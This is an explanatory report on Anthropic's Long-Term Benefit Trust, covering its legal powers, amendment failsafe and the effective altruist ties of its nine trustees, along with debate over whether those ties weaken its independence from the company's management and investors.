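# Effective altruist ties of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust trustees and the Trust's independence

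## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and what powers was it given in 2023?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five outsiders who elect and remove a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Its members, the trustees, own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. The company wanted someone other than its investors to have power over the board when a decision about AI could affect the public at large.

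Most of the first five trustees had some tie to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Several of Anthropic's founders and early funders had such ties too, which started an argument about whether the Trust is independent. Critics doubt that people from the founders' circle would stand up to them. Defenders reply that people who worried about AI early are the right ones to hold an AI company to its promises. By October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the five still serving, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The make-up of the founding group still matters because trustees elect their own successors.

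### Anthropic and effective altruism

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an October 2023 article, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust for the company, write that the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that law did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that a company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. This plan required a lot of money from investors, but Anthropic also wanted to be able to disappoint those investors if safety required it.

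Effective altruism (EA) grew out of two small groups. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund to start GiveWell in New York in 2007. It compares charities by how much good an extra dollar does. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The Oxford group set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2011, which gave the movement its name and now runs its conferences. Much of the movement's money has come through Open Philanthropy, a funder that began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

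Effective altruists at first favoured malaria nets and other cheap health measures, and they came to AI by much the same reasoning. They commonly rank causes by how big the problem is, how few people already work on it and how much more work would help. An AI catastrophe could in the worst case kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on preventing one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Many people in the movement doubt such numbers, and global health remains one of its main causes.

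Some of the same people were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded research on AI risk for years, led the company's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's largest donors, led the second in 2022, a few months before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

### Why Anthropic thought an ordinary board was not enough

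Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The board picks the chief executive, so whoever picks the board, normally the stockholders, has great indirect influence. In its announcement of 19 September 2023, Anthropic described how directors answer to stockholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. It added that companies often pay directors in shares so that they gain when stockholders gain. Customers, workers and neighbours do not have the same rights as stockholders.

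Anthropic argued that a board answering only to stockholders serves the public less well as a company's externalities grow. Externalities are costs or benefits that a deal between two parties puts on others who never agreed to it. Factory pollution was one of Anthropic's examples. People living downwind of a factory, unlike its customers and workers, have no contract through which to bargain with it. Anthropic thought AI might produce the largest externalities yet, including national security risks, economic disruption and even threats to humanity, but also enormous gains in health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities to some degree, but Anthropic said they had yet to catch up with AI.

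Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a Delaware company form with a public purpose written into the charter. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

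A Delaware court showed in July 2026 how much freedom this gives a board. Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe the case in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The directors of MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a rescue deal that let two lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who hand over control must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty and dismissed the claims.

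So the PBC form protects directors who want to put the public first but does very little to constrain those who don't. The public purpose gives outsiders no claim against directors under the statute, and only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Even then, a decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, saying that PBC status allowed directors to weigh the public interest legally but left them accountable for it only to stockholders.

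### What the company set up

Anthropic originally planned the Trust as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which it wrote into the documents for its first investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Until then, Anthropic reworked the legal structure, had outside lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in it, and searched for members.

When its third round of fundraising, the Series C, closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The Trust's power comes from this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The stock had very little financial value from the start, and Anthropic's listing documents, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describe it as having no economic rights. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust would elect one of the board's five directors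 at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It was to have this majority within four years, by 2027, regardless of fundraising. The same reorganisation gave Series C and later investors a director of their own.

Anthropic gave two reasons for introducing the Trust gradually. Doing so left room to correct mistakes in a structure the company called an experiment. Anthropic also assumed that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its products affect more of society.

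The Trust also gets advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The announcement called these rights "protective provisions", a phrase that in venture capital usually means a right to block something, but Anthropic described only a right to be notified. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer who went through the company's charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Trustees who opposed such an action would have to work through the directors they had elected. Those directors owe the company and its stockholders the same legal duties as everyone else on the board, and are not the Trust's delegates.

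A separate agreement lets trustees request from Anthropic any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a declared purpose and has no beneficiary. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows such trusts. An ordinary trust manages property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Trust's purpose matches Anthropic's, and its trustees must use their powers to see that the company responsibly balances profit, its public purpose and the interests of those it affects.

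Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events, not with day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought public benefit and profit mostly align. The Trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign states, despite commercial pressure to be first to market. This was only an expectation, and neither the company nor its lawyers described a rule for where ordinary strategy ends.

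### Who chooses the trustees, and who can change the rules

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. They were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a legal home for several EA organisations. Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely course.

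Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. A few weeks after the announcement, Morley and colleagues added that trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. On this account, the company can advise on appointments but cannot veto them. The lawyers compared the system to the way a nonprofit hospital's board fills its own seats, and explained the short terms as a way for trustees to keep reassessing one another. A self-electing group is hard for outsiders to capture, but it can also keep choosing people like its current members. The company is the only outside party that the rules require trustees to consult.

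The Trust Agreement, the legal document that governs the Trust, can change in three ways, and the same procedures cover material changes to the Trust's rights in the company's charter:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board can agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of directors. After that, presumably, the trustees would be making a deal with a board mostly of their own choosing.
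- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make the change alone, whatever the trustees think. This is the failsafe.

A failsafe made sense because few people get a new institution right at the first attempt, and investors were funding a company whose board would one day answer largely to five strangers. Anthropic also wanted the Trust to survive attempts to get round it "while the stakes are high", so the required supermajority rises as the Trust's powers grow. But neither the company nor its lawyers published the percentages in 2023, and the strength of the arrangement depends on them. If a few large stockholders could assemble the necessary votes, the trustees would keep their seats only as long as those holders tolerated them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the EA movement's online forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown that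 the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The Trust Agreement stayed private for three years. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "trust and founder agreements" among the documents the company filed for its listing in October 2026.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue to enforce it, so Delaware law allows its founding document to appoint someone else to do so. The Trust Agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees stopped paying attention, the parties with a right to sue them, as the lawyers describe it, would be the company they oversee and its investors, who might be content with inattentive trustees. The public, for whose benefit Anthropic created the Trust, has no right to sue.

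### Three meanings of "independent"

Anthropic has called the Trust independent since first announcing it. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic described the trustees as independent of its "management and investors", on the grounds that they hold no equity, have no share in the profits and are paid only for their time and service. "Independent" can mean at least three different things here, and a trustee could be independent in one sense but not the others.

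The 2023 design focused most on making the Trust independent of investors. A trustee with no shares loses no money if a delayed product costs Anthropic a billion dollars. Anthropic calls this being "financially disinterested". The failsafe weakens that independence, since investors might still be able to vote the Trust's powers away.

Owning no equity does little to establish that the trustees are independent of Anthropic's management. Their independence also depends on who appointed them, whom they must consult about successors, and who controls the information they see. In 2023 the company had a role in all three. But as far as Anthropic's and its lawyers' descriptions show, the company could not dismiss a trustee for being difficult, which is an important protection.

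Another kind of independence is from a network of friends, former colleagues, funders and shared beliefs. Such a network might lead a trustee to see a hard question as the founders do, without anybody applying pressure. Neither the announcement nor the lawyers' article mentions this kind of independence, and neither includes a rule limiting how many trustees may come from the same movement. The board's own criteria probably made such ties more likely. It wanted people who already understood the risks and likely course of AI, and in 2023 a large share of the people who had spent years on that subject worked in or around effective altruism.

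## Who have the trustees been, and how close was each to effective altruism?

Nine people have served on the Trust. One of them, Zach Robinson, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism for most of his time as a trustee, a tie about as clear as possible. The others' ties are harder to judge because EA has no membership list, so outsiders have to go by jobs, advisory roles and grants. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Someone who leads an EA organisation has made a career in the movement, whereas someone who runs a think tank with an EA grant may hardly have thought about the movement.

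### The first five trustees

Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described the first trustees' backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It did not mention effective altruism, though anyone who knew the movement would have recognised Robinson's employer, Effective Ventures US.

Jason Matheny's documented ties to effective altruism are grants. Before he took over RAND, a large research institute that works mostly for the US government, he directed IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and worked in the White House. He also led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the center, according to a copy of the grant page on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

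Open Philanthropy continued to back Matheny at RAND. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023 and wrote that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists the next gift as $10.5 million in October 2023, when Matheny was already a trustee. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's work on biosecurity. *RAND Corporation*, a page from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, records another $2.5 million in May 2025, long after he had left the Trust. Three more gifts listed by Open Philanthropy bring the total to $46 million.

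Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all of this money. Funders more often pay for a particular project, so these gifts suggest a good deal of trust in him personally, but they do not show that he considered himself an effective altruist. He left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

Paul Christiano had a more direct connection. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei advised it at the same time, so the role connected Christiano to Anthropic's leadership as well as to an EA funder. Christiano left the Trust in April 2024 for a government job. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists him as the institute's head of AI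 safety, part of a leadership team the commerce secretary announced on 16 April.

Robinson worked at Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, before he became interim head of Effective Ventures US. In February 2024 he moved to run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a project under that organisation's legal umbrella. CEA depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which lists a grant of about $23.2 million to support it. Robinson stayed on the Trust throughout, although some effective altruists worried that his seat would make it awkward for people in the movement to criticise Anthropic. His term ended in January 2026.

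Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to improve health care in poorer countries. He was previously a managing director at GiveWell and has spoken at several of CEA's EA Global conferences. Because he worked for GiveWell himself, his tie to effective altruism does not depend on who funds his present employer. But having worked at a charity evaluator does not mean he shares the movement's views about AI.

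### The dispute over Kanika Bahl

The fifth founding trustee, Kanika Bahl, runs Evidence Action, a charity that delivers cheap health measures such as deworming pills and clean water. In 2025 an effective altruist published a list of Anthropic's links to the movement and included Bahl because GiveWell had long funded her charity.

Lorenzo Buonanno, another participant in the discussion, objected that taking a grant does not make anyone a member of the community. He pointed out that Bahl was working in global health before effective altruism existed, and that many people with Open Philanthropy grants do not consider themselves part of the community. He compared them to charities with Catholic donors, which are not necessarily Catholic. He later conceded that Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main funder for many years, and that this made the link stronger than he had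 first thought.

Buonanno seems right about membership, since a deworming programme can meet GiveWell's standards whatever the person in charge believes. But the head of a charity has a practical reason to stay on good terms with its largest funder, regardless of her beliefs. It is less clear whether this matters for overseeing an AI company. GiveWell has no apparent stake in how Anthropic trains its models, while Moskovitz, who backs Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in the company.

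There is little reason to think Bahl is an effective altruist, but she did have a connection to EA money. Much of the disagreement about how "EA" the Trust was comes from people confusing whether a trustee is an effective altruist with whether the trustee had any connection to EA money.

### The trustees who came later

Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees for about a year after Christiano left. Richard Fontaine joined them in 2025. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic stressed his national security experience, which included work at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

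Nothing in that career suggests any involvement in effective altruism, but his think tank has received about $13.7 million of EA money in four grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* page describes a grant of $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military uses of AI, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $116,744 in October 2020. The other two were three-year grants for work on AI policy. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* page lists the first of these, from July 2022, at $5,149,398, and Good Ventures lists the second at $8,324,325.

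This was a significant amount for the think tank. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* profile record $12.2 million in grants to it between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, with about $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024, followed by the Smith Richardson Foundation, with $2.1 million over five years. Grants promised over three years are paid gradually, which may explain why the filings show less than the funder's own pages. The filings leave out money from companies and governments, so Good Ventures' share of the think tank's total income was probably lower than these figures suggest. Open Philanthropy also gave the money for a field of work, whereas it let Matheny spend the money it gave him as he liked. Fontaine did not have that discretion.

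Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined on 21 January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and had been a justice of the California Supreme Court. According to Anthropic (2026), he also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, had served in three presidential administrations and had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models with computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

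Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, continuing the shift towards trustees with long public careers, though he did not directly replace either of the departing EA figures. He spent much of his academic career as an economist at Princeton and won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for his research on the Great Depression and the role of banks in financial crises. He became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2006, a year before GiveWell opened. Anthropic said he would help with its research on how AI is changing the economy.

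Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the Trust in October 2026. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Kahn reports that Stubbs is the first physicist on the Trust and that he uses AI tools in his research every day.

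Neither Anthropic's announcements nor Kahn's article mentions any link between the last three and effective altruism. This is only modest evidence that no links exist, since a company is unlikely to mention a conference talk or a giving pledge in a press release. But unlike Robinson, none of the three had made a career in the movement.

Anthropic had not announced another trustee by 10 November 2026, judging by the newest entries on its *Announcements* page. That left four trustees and an empty seat.

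| Trustee | On the Trust | Main post while a trustee | Documented EA tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | Head of RAND | Ran institutions with large Open Philanthropy grants |
| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action | Runs a charity with long-term GiveWell funding |
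| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | Effective Ventures US, then CEA | Led both; earlier worked at Open Philanthropy |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since September 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director at GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Runs a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants |
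| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment until July | None in Anthropic's announcement |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Fellow at the Brookings Institution | None in Anthropic's announcement |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Professor at Harvard | None in Kahn's report |

### How many trustees had ties?

How close the trustees were to effective altruism (EA) depends heavily on what counts as a tie. A strict test would include only people who have led or worked for EA organisations, such as GiveWell. A looser test would add their advisers, and the loosest would add anyone who runs an organisation with substantial grants from an EA funder.

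| Test | September 2023 | After April 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led or worked for an EA organisation | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| The same, plus advisers | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| The same, plus heads of bodies with EA grants | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

It is therefore true that every founding trustee had some connection to EA or its money, and also true that only two of the five had worked for an EA organisation. A critic who says that effective altruists filled the Trust in 2023 is relying on the loosest test without saying so. On the other hand, someone who waves the connection away has to explain why a year-long search ended with five people who all had one. (The explanation may be innocent. Open Philanthropy was one of the few large funders of work on AI risk at the time, so many people who knew the subject would have come across its money.)

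The strict test also depends on how GiveWell is classified. If it counts as a charity evaluator that effective altruists like, rather than as an EA organisation, Shah no longer meets the test and only Robinson does. The counts then become one of five, one of three and none of four.

The Trust's membership was closest to the movement in 2024, even though nobody with an EA background had joined. Matheny and Christiano left, both for reasons connected with government policy, and the trustees did not fill their seats for more than a year. The share of trustees who had held EA jobs rose from two-fifths to two-thirds only because the Trust shrank. Starting with Fontaine, the new trustees came from national security, law, economics and physics, and by late 2026 the share with ties had fallen on all of these tests. Shah remained chair, though, and had helped choose each newcomer.

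### The founders and early investors

These ties attract much more attention because Anthropic's leaders have ties too. Dario Amodei's connection to effective altruism is more than a decade older than Anthropic. His sister Daniela has said that he was a fan of GiveWell as early as 2007 or 2008. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and had an advisory role at Open Philanthropy.

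Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, helped build Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. She told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee and the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

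Some effective altruists found these answers evasive. One Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement said the company is far more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, but far less than an actual EA organisation. This is probably the fairest short description available. He thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but had some sympathy for anyone whose old statements a journalist is searching for contradictions.

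The early investors' ties to EA are easier to establish. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were among the largest funders in EA's history. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold Bankman-Fried's stake. Moskovitz has the most extensive ties to the Trust, through Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND, CEA, the Center for a New American Security and, by Buonanno's account, Evidence Action. Four of the nine trustees were running one of those organisations when they served.

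## Do these ties make the trustees a weaker check on Anthropic?

There is no public evidence that a trustee has gone easy on Anthropic out of loyalty to a friend or to effective altruism. Critics worry about a hard case that may not have come up yet, such as the company's leaders wanting to release a model that well-informed outsiders think is too dangerous.

### Picking people from the founders' circle

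The board that chose the first trustees included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy. They chose at least one old acquaintance, Christiano, who had once lived in a group house with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the EA movement's forum.

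People are often reluctant to confront someone who gave them a position, especially if they like that person. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing them might help preserve the company's mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

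Somebody had to choose the first trustees, though, and it would have been odd for investors to choose the members of a body meant to resist them. The founders' influence should also fade as trustees elect their own successors, and nothing suggests that Fontaine, Bernanke or Stubbs knew the founders socially. So this argument was fairly strong in 2023 and is much weaker now, although Shah is still the chair and trustees still have to consult the company about new members.

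Christiano's later career also counts against the idea that people from this circle are loyal to Anthropic. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls one of Anthropic's main rivals.

### Sharing the founders' beliefs

An honest trustee can still overlook a risk by reasoning the same way as the people taking it. Anyone who accepts the founders' view that only a leading company can make AI safer can justify almost any release on the grounds that a less careful company might otherwise develop the same technology first. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, and dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause in some circumstances. A trustee who has heard this argument from friends for ten years may find it more convincing than an outsider would.

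But effective altruists disagree about Anthropic. In 2025, an Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the wider AI safety community has since split over the company. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

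Not all of these critics are effective altruists, but they show that fear of AI does not make people sympathetic to Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about the people Anthropic picked, since a company is unlikely to offer a seat to someone who wants it to stop. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, they praised Anthropic's leadership on safety in the company's announcement. This praise is weak evidence, because people rarely complain in farewell statements.

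### Money for the cause

The trustees own no shares, but causes they care about may benefit if the shares rise in value. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and many employees with EA sympathies also hold shares. In March 2025, when the company was worth about $61.5 billion, one forum member guessed that EA-aligned people held $5 billion to $30 billion of its equity, or more. Nolan puts the company's value at the end of its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion, nearly 29 times as much, although new shares have diluted the old ones.

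This creates an unusual conflict of interest, which might be stronger for more sincerely altruistic trustees. A trustee might have to decide whether to support a six-month delay that would lower the share price by a tenth. She would lose nothing herself. But if she expects the founders' money to pay for cheap health programmes, she may think the delay would lead to deaths by leaving less money for them.

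The trustees' employers could benefit more directly, since Evidence Action, CEA and the Clinton Health Access Initiative all rely on donors. One effective altruist, writing in 2026 about groups that scrutinise AI companies, compared donations from Anthropic's staff with a drug company's funding of the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if everyone is honest, the institute will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work.

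No gift from Anthropic, its founders or its staff to any of those three organisations is publicly known. Employees may well have given privately, but for now this is only a potential conflict of interest. The founders' pledge also leaves them free to give to causes unrelated to effective altruism.

A trustee without EA ties could have the same problem. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn describes as separate from the Trust. The fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may also help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. At the first-day share price, 5% of the company was worth nearly $90 billion. All four current trustees work for a charity, a think tank or a university, any of which might seek a grant. An obvious remedy would be to bar the fund from giving to trustees' employers, but Kahn mentions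 no such rule.

### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's candour

Outsiders can judge these conflicts only if they know about the ties. In March 2025, effective altruists argued over whether Anthropic was playing down its ties to the movement. *Wired* had just published the interview in which Daniela Amodei called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term" and Askell said it was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Amodei had also said that she was "not the expert on effective altruism".

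burner2 replied on 30 March with a post whose title echoed OpenAI's board, which had accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of not being "consistently candid" when it fired him in 2023. burner2 did not mind the Amodeis rejecting the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. The post listed the company's ties to the movement, including the three trustees of the time. It put the remarks down to a decision to keep away from a brand with bad associations. They could simply have said that EA principles motivate many people at Anthropic, burner2 wrote, and the evasion made it harder to trust the company to be honest when more was at stake.

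Some commenters were harsher. One could only see Amodei's remark about not being an expert as a lie, because she is married to Karnofsky. The commenter quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting the website was unfair, and one pointed out that marrying an expert does not make you one.

Lorenzo Buonanno, who also disputed Bahl's inclusion in the list, defended the two women. He thought they were honestly saying that they did not belong to EA as a social community, which is different from not caring about doing good. He said that much of the evidence against them was more than ten years old, and that many people who signed the giving pledge never considered themselves effective altruists. He added that the whole complaint rested on 44 words in an article that also mentioned the early investors' links to the movement.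 Another commenter said the post's title implied a pattern but its text showed only one interview.

The interview would have given the wrong idea to a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic, but one interview is weak evidence of a policy. The 2023 announcement of the trustees also didn't mention effective altruism, which makes the charge a little more plausible.

The dispute also bears on the Trust's independence, though its participants did not discuss this. If the Amodeis really have drifted away from effective altruism, trustees from that movement are less close to management than critics suppose.

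A commenter called Jason thought the effective altruism movement had a conflict of interest over Anthropic, though he found it slightly awkward to say that a movement can have one. Effective altruists believed that their allies held vast wealth in this single company, and hoped those allies would spend it on the movement's goals. They might therefore go easy on Anthropic, be too hard on OpenAI, or skew their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Some might keep quiet just because a possible funder held shares.

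Jason said he would not trust effective altruists' opinion of cryptocurrency either, or of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. But the movement never treated those as causes, whereas AI is one of its main ones. He thought outsiders could reasonably expect effective altruists to prove their proposals were unbiased, and he suggested some kind of separation between funders with Anthropic stakes and the people who decide on grants.

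Jason was writing about the movement as a whole, but Robinson's two jobs gave him the same conflict personally. Another commenter wanted effective altruists to keep Anthropic out of their EA Global conferences and stop advertising its jobs. If CEA had considered this proposal while Robinson ran it, he would have had to decide whether to shut out a company he was also supposed to oversee. That particular problem ended when he left the Trust.

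### Independent of investors or of management?

Defenders of the trustees argue that people with no shares can disappoint shareholders without losing money themselves, and that people who have worried about AI for years are the most likely to do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports, in general terms, that supporters consider trustees without a financial stake a meaningful if imperfect check. The article adds that ignoring someone as well known as Bernanke would damage the company's reputation.

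If investors wanted a quick release and Dario Amodei wanted to wait, trustees who shared his worries would probably support him. Such trustees are a good safeguard against investors pushing Anthropic into recklessness, at least while investors do not use the failsafe.

The trustees' lack of shares would not help them much if Amodei wanted to release a model over the objections of some of his safety researchers. He might think the model is safe enough, or that Anthropic must release it to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The trustees would have to tell a man who shares their values, and knows more about the technology than most of them, that he is wrong. The founders now control general stockholder votes, so this kind of disagreement may matter more than a revolt by investors.

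OpenAI's board acted against its own chief executive when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Some of the directors who fired him had EA ties, while others, such as Adam D'Angelo, apparently had none. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. EA ties did not make the directors who had them timid, but Altman had not come from effective altruism, so they were not confronting someone from their own movement. Staff and investors also got him reinstated within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left.

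Jason also doubted that EA beliefs protect people from the temptations of money and power. He pointed to FTX, where several effective altruists besides Bankman-Fried were involved in the scandal. He wrote that the measles vaccine works well enough for most people to stop thinking about measles, but people at serious risk from flu take other precautions as well as the vaccine. He thought people should treat good values like the flu vaccine until they had evidence that those values gave stronger protection. On that view, trustees who care about AI risk are worth having, but Anthropic needs other safeguards against its leaders.

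The Trust has weakened one of these safeguards as a side effect. Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust has power over a majority of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

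### Critics outside the movement

No politician or investor appears to have publicly objected to a trustee by name because of effective altruism. Outsiders have mostly complained about secrecy and power. Writing four days before Anthropic published its listing documents, Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal* called the Trust opaque and said the company had not disclosed the rules governing it. His article appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

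Critics cited by Kahn say the Trust and the founders' extra votes together leave public shareholders with little influence. This criticism is almost the opposite of the fear that the trustees are too weak.

Nolan discusses Anthropic's EA roots, but her article is mainly about whether its safety culture can survive as it grows. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic wanted to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to its original vision. That response to doubts about the company doesn't address concerns about who oversees it.

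### The missing AI safety specialists

Some people who worry about AI risk have nearly the opposite complaint, that the Trust no longer has enough people like Christiano. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the early critique of the failsafe, said in 2024 that it might be "quite concerning" if the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts, Christiano and Matheny, without replacing them with other experts. He was also disappointed that he had not heard sooner, as Matheny had been gone for months.

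Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to the subject in 2026, when the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but seemed weaker on loss of control, in which people can no longer stop AI systems from pursuing unintended goals.

He noted one partial exception, Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bernanke evidently takes the danger seriously, but this does not equip him to judge whether Anthropic has tested a new model properly. Stubbs, who joined later, has spent his career weighing scientific evidence, though not in AI safety.

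Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) after reading the listing documents. The Trust looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

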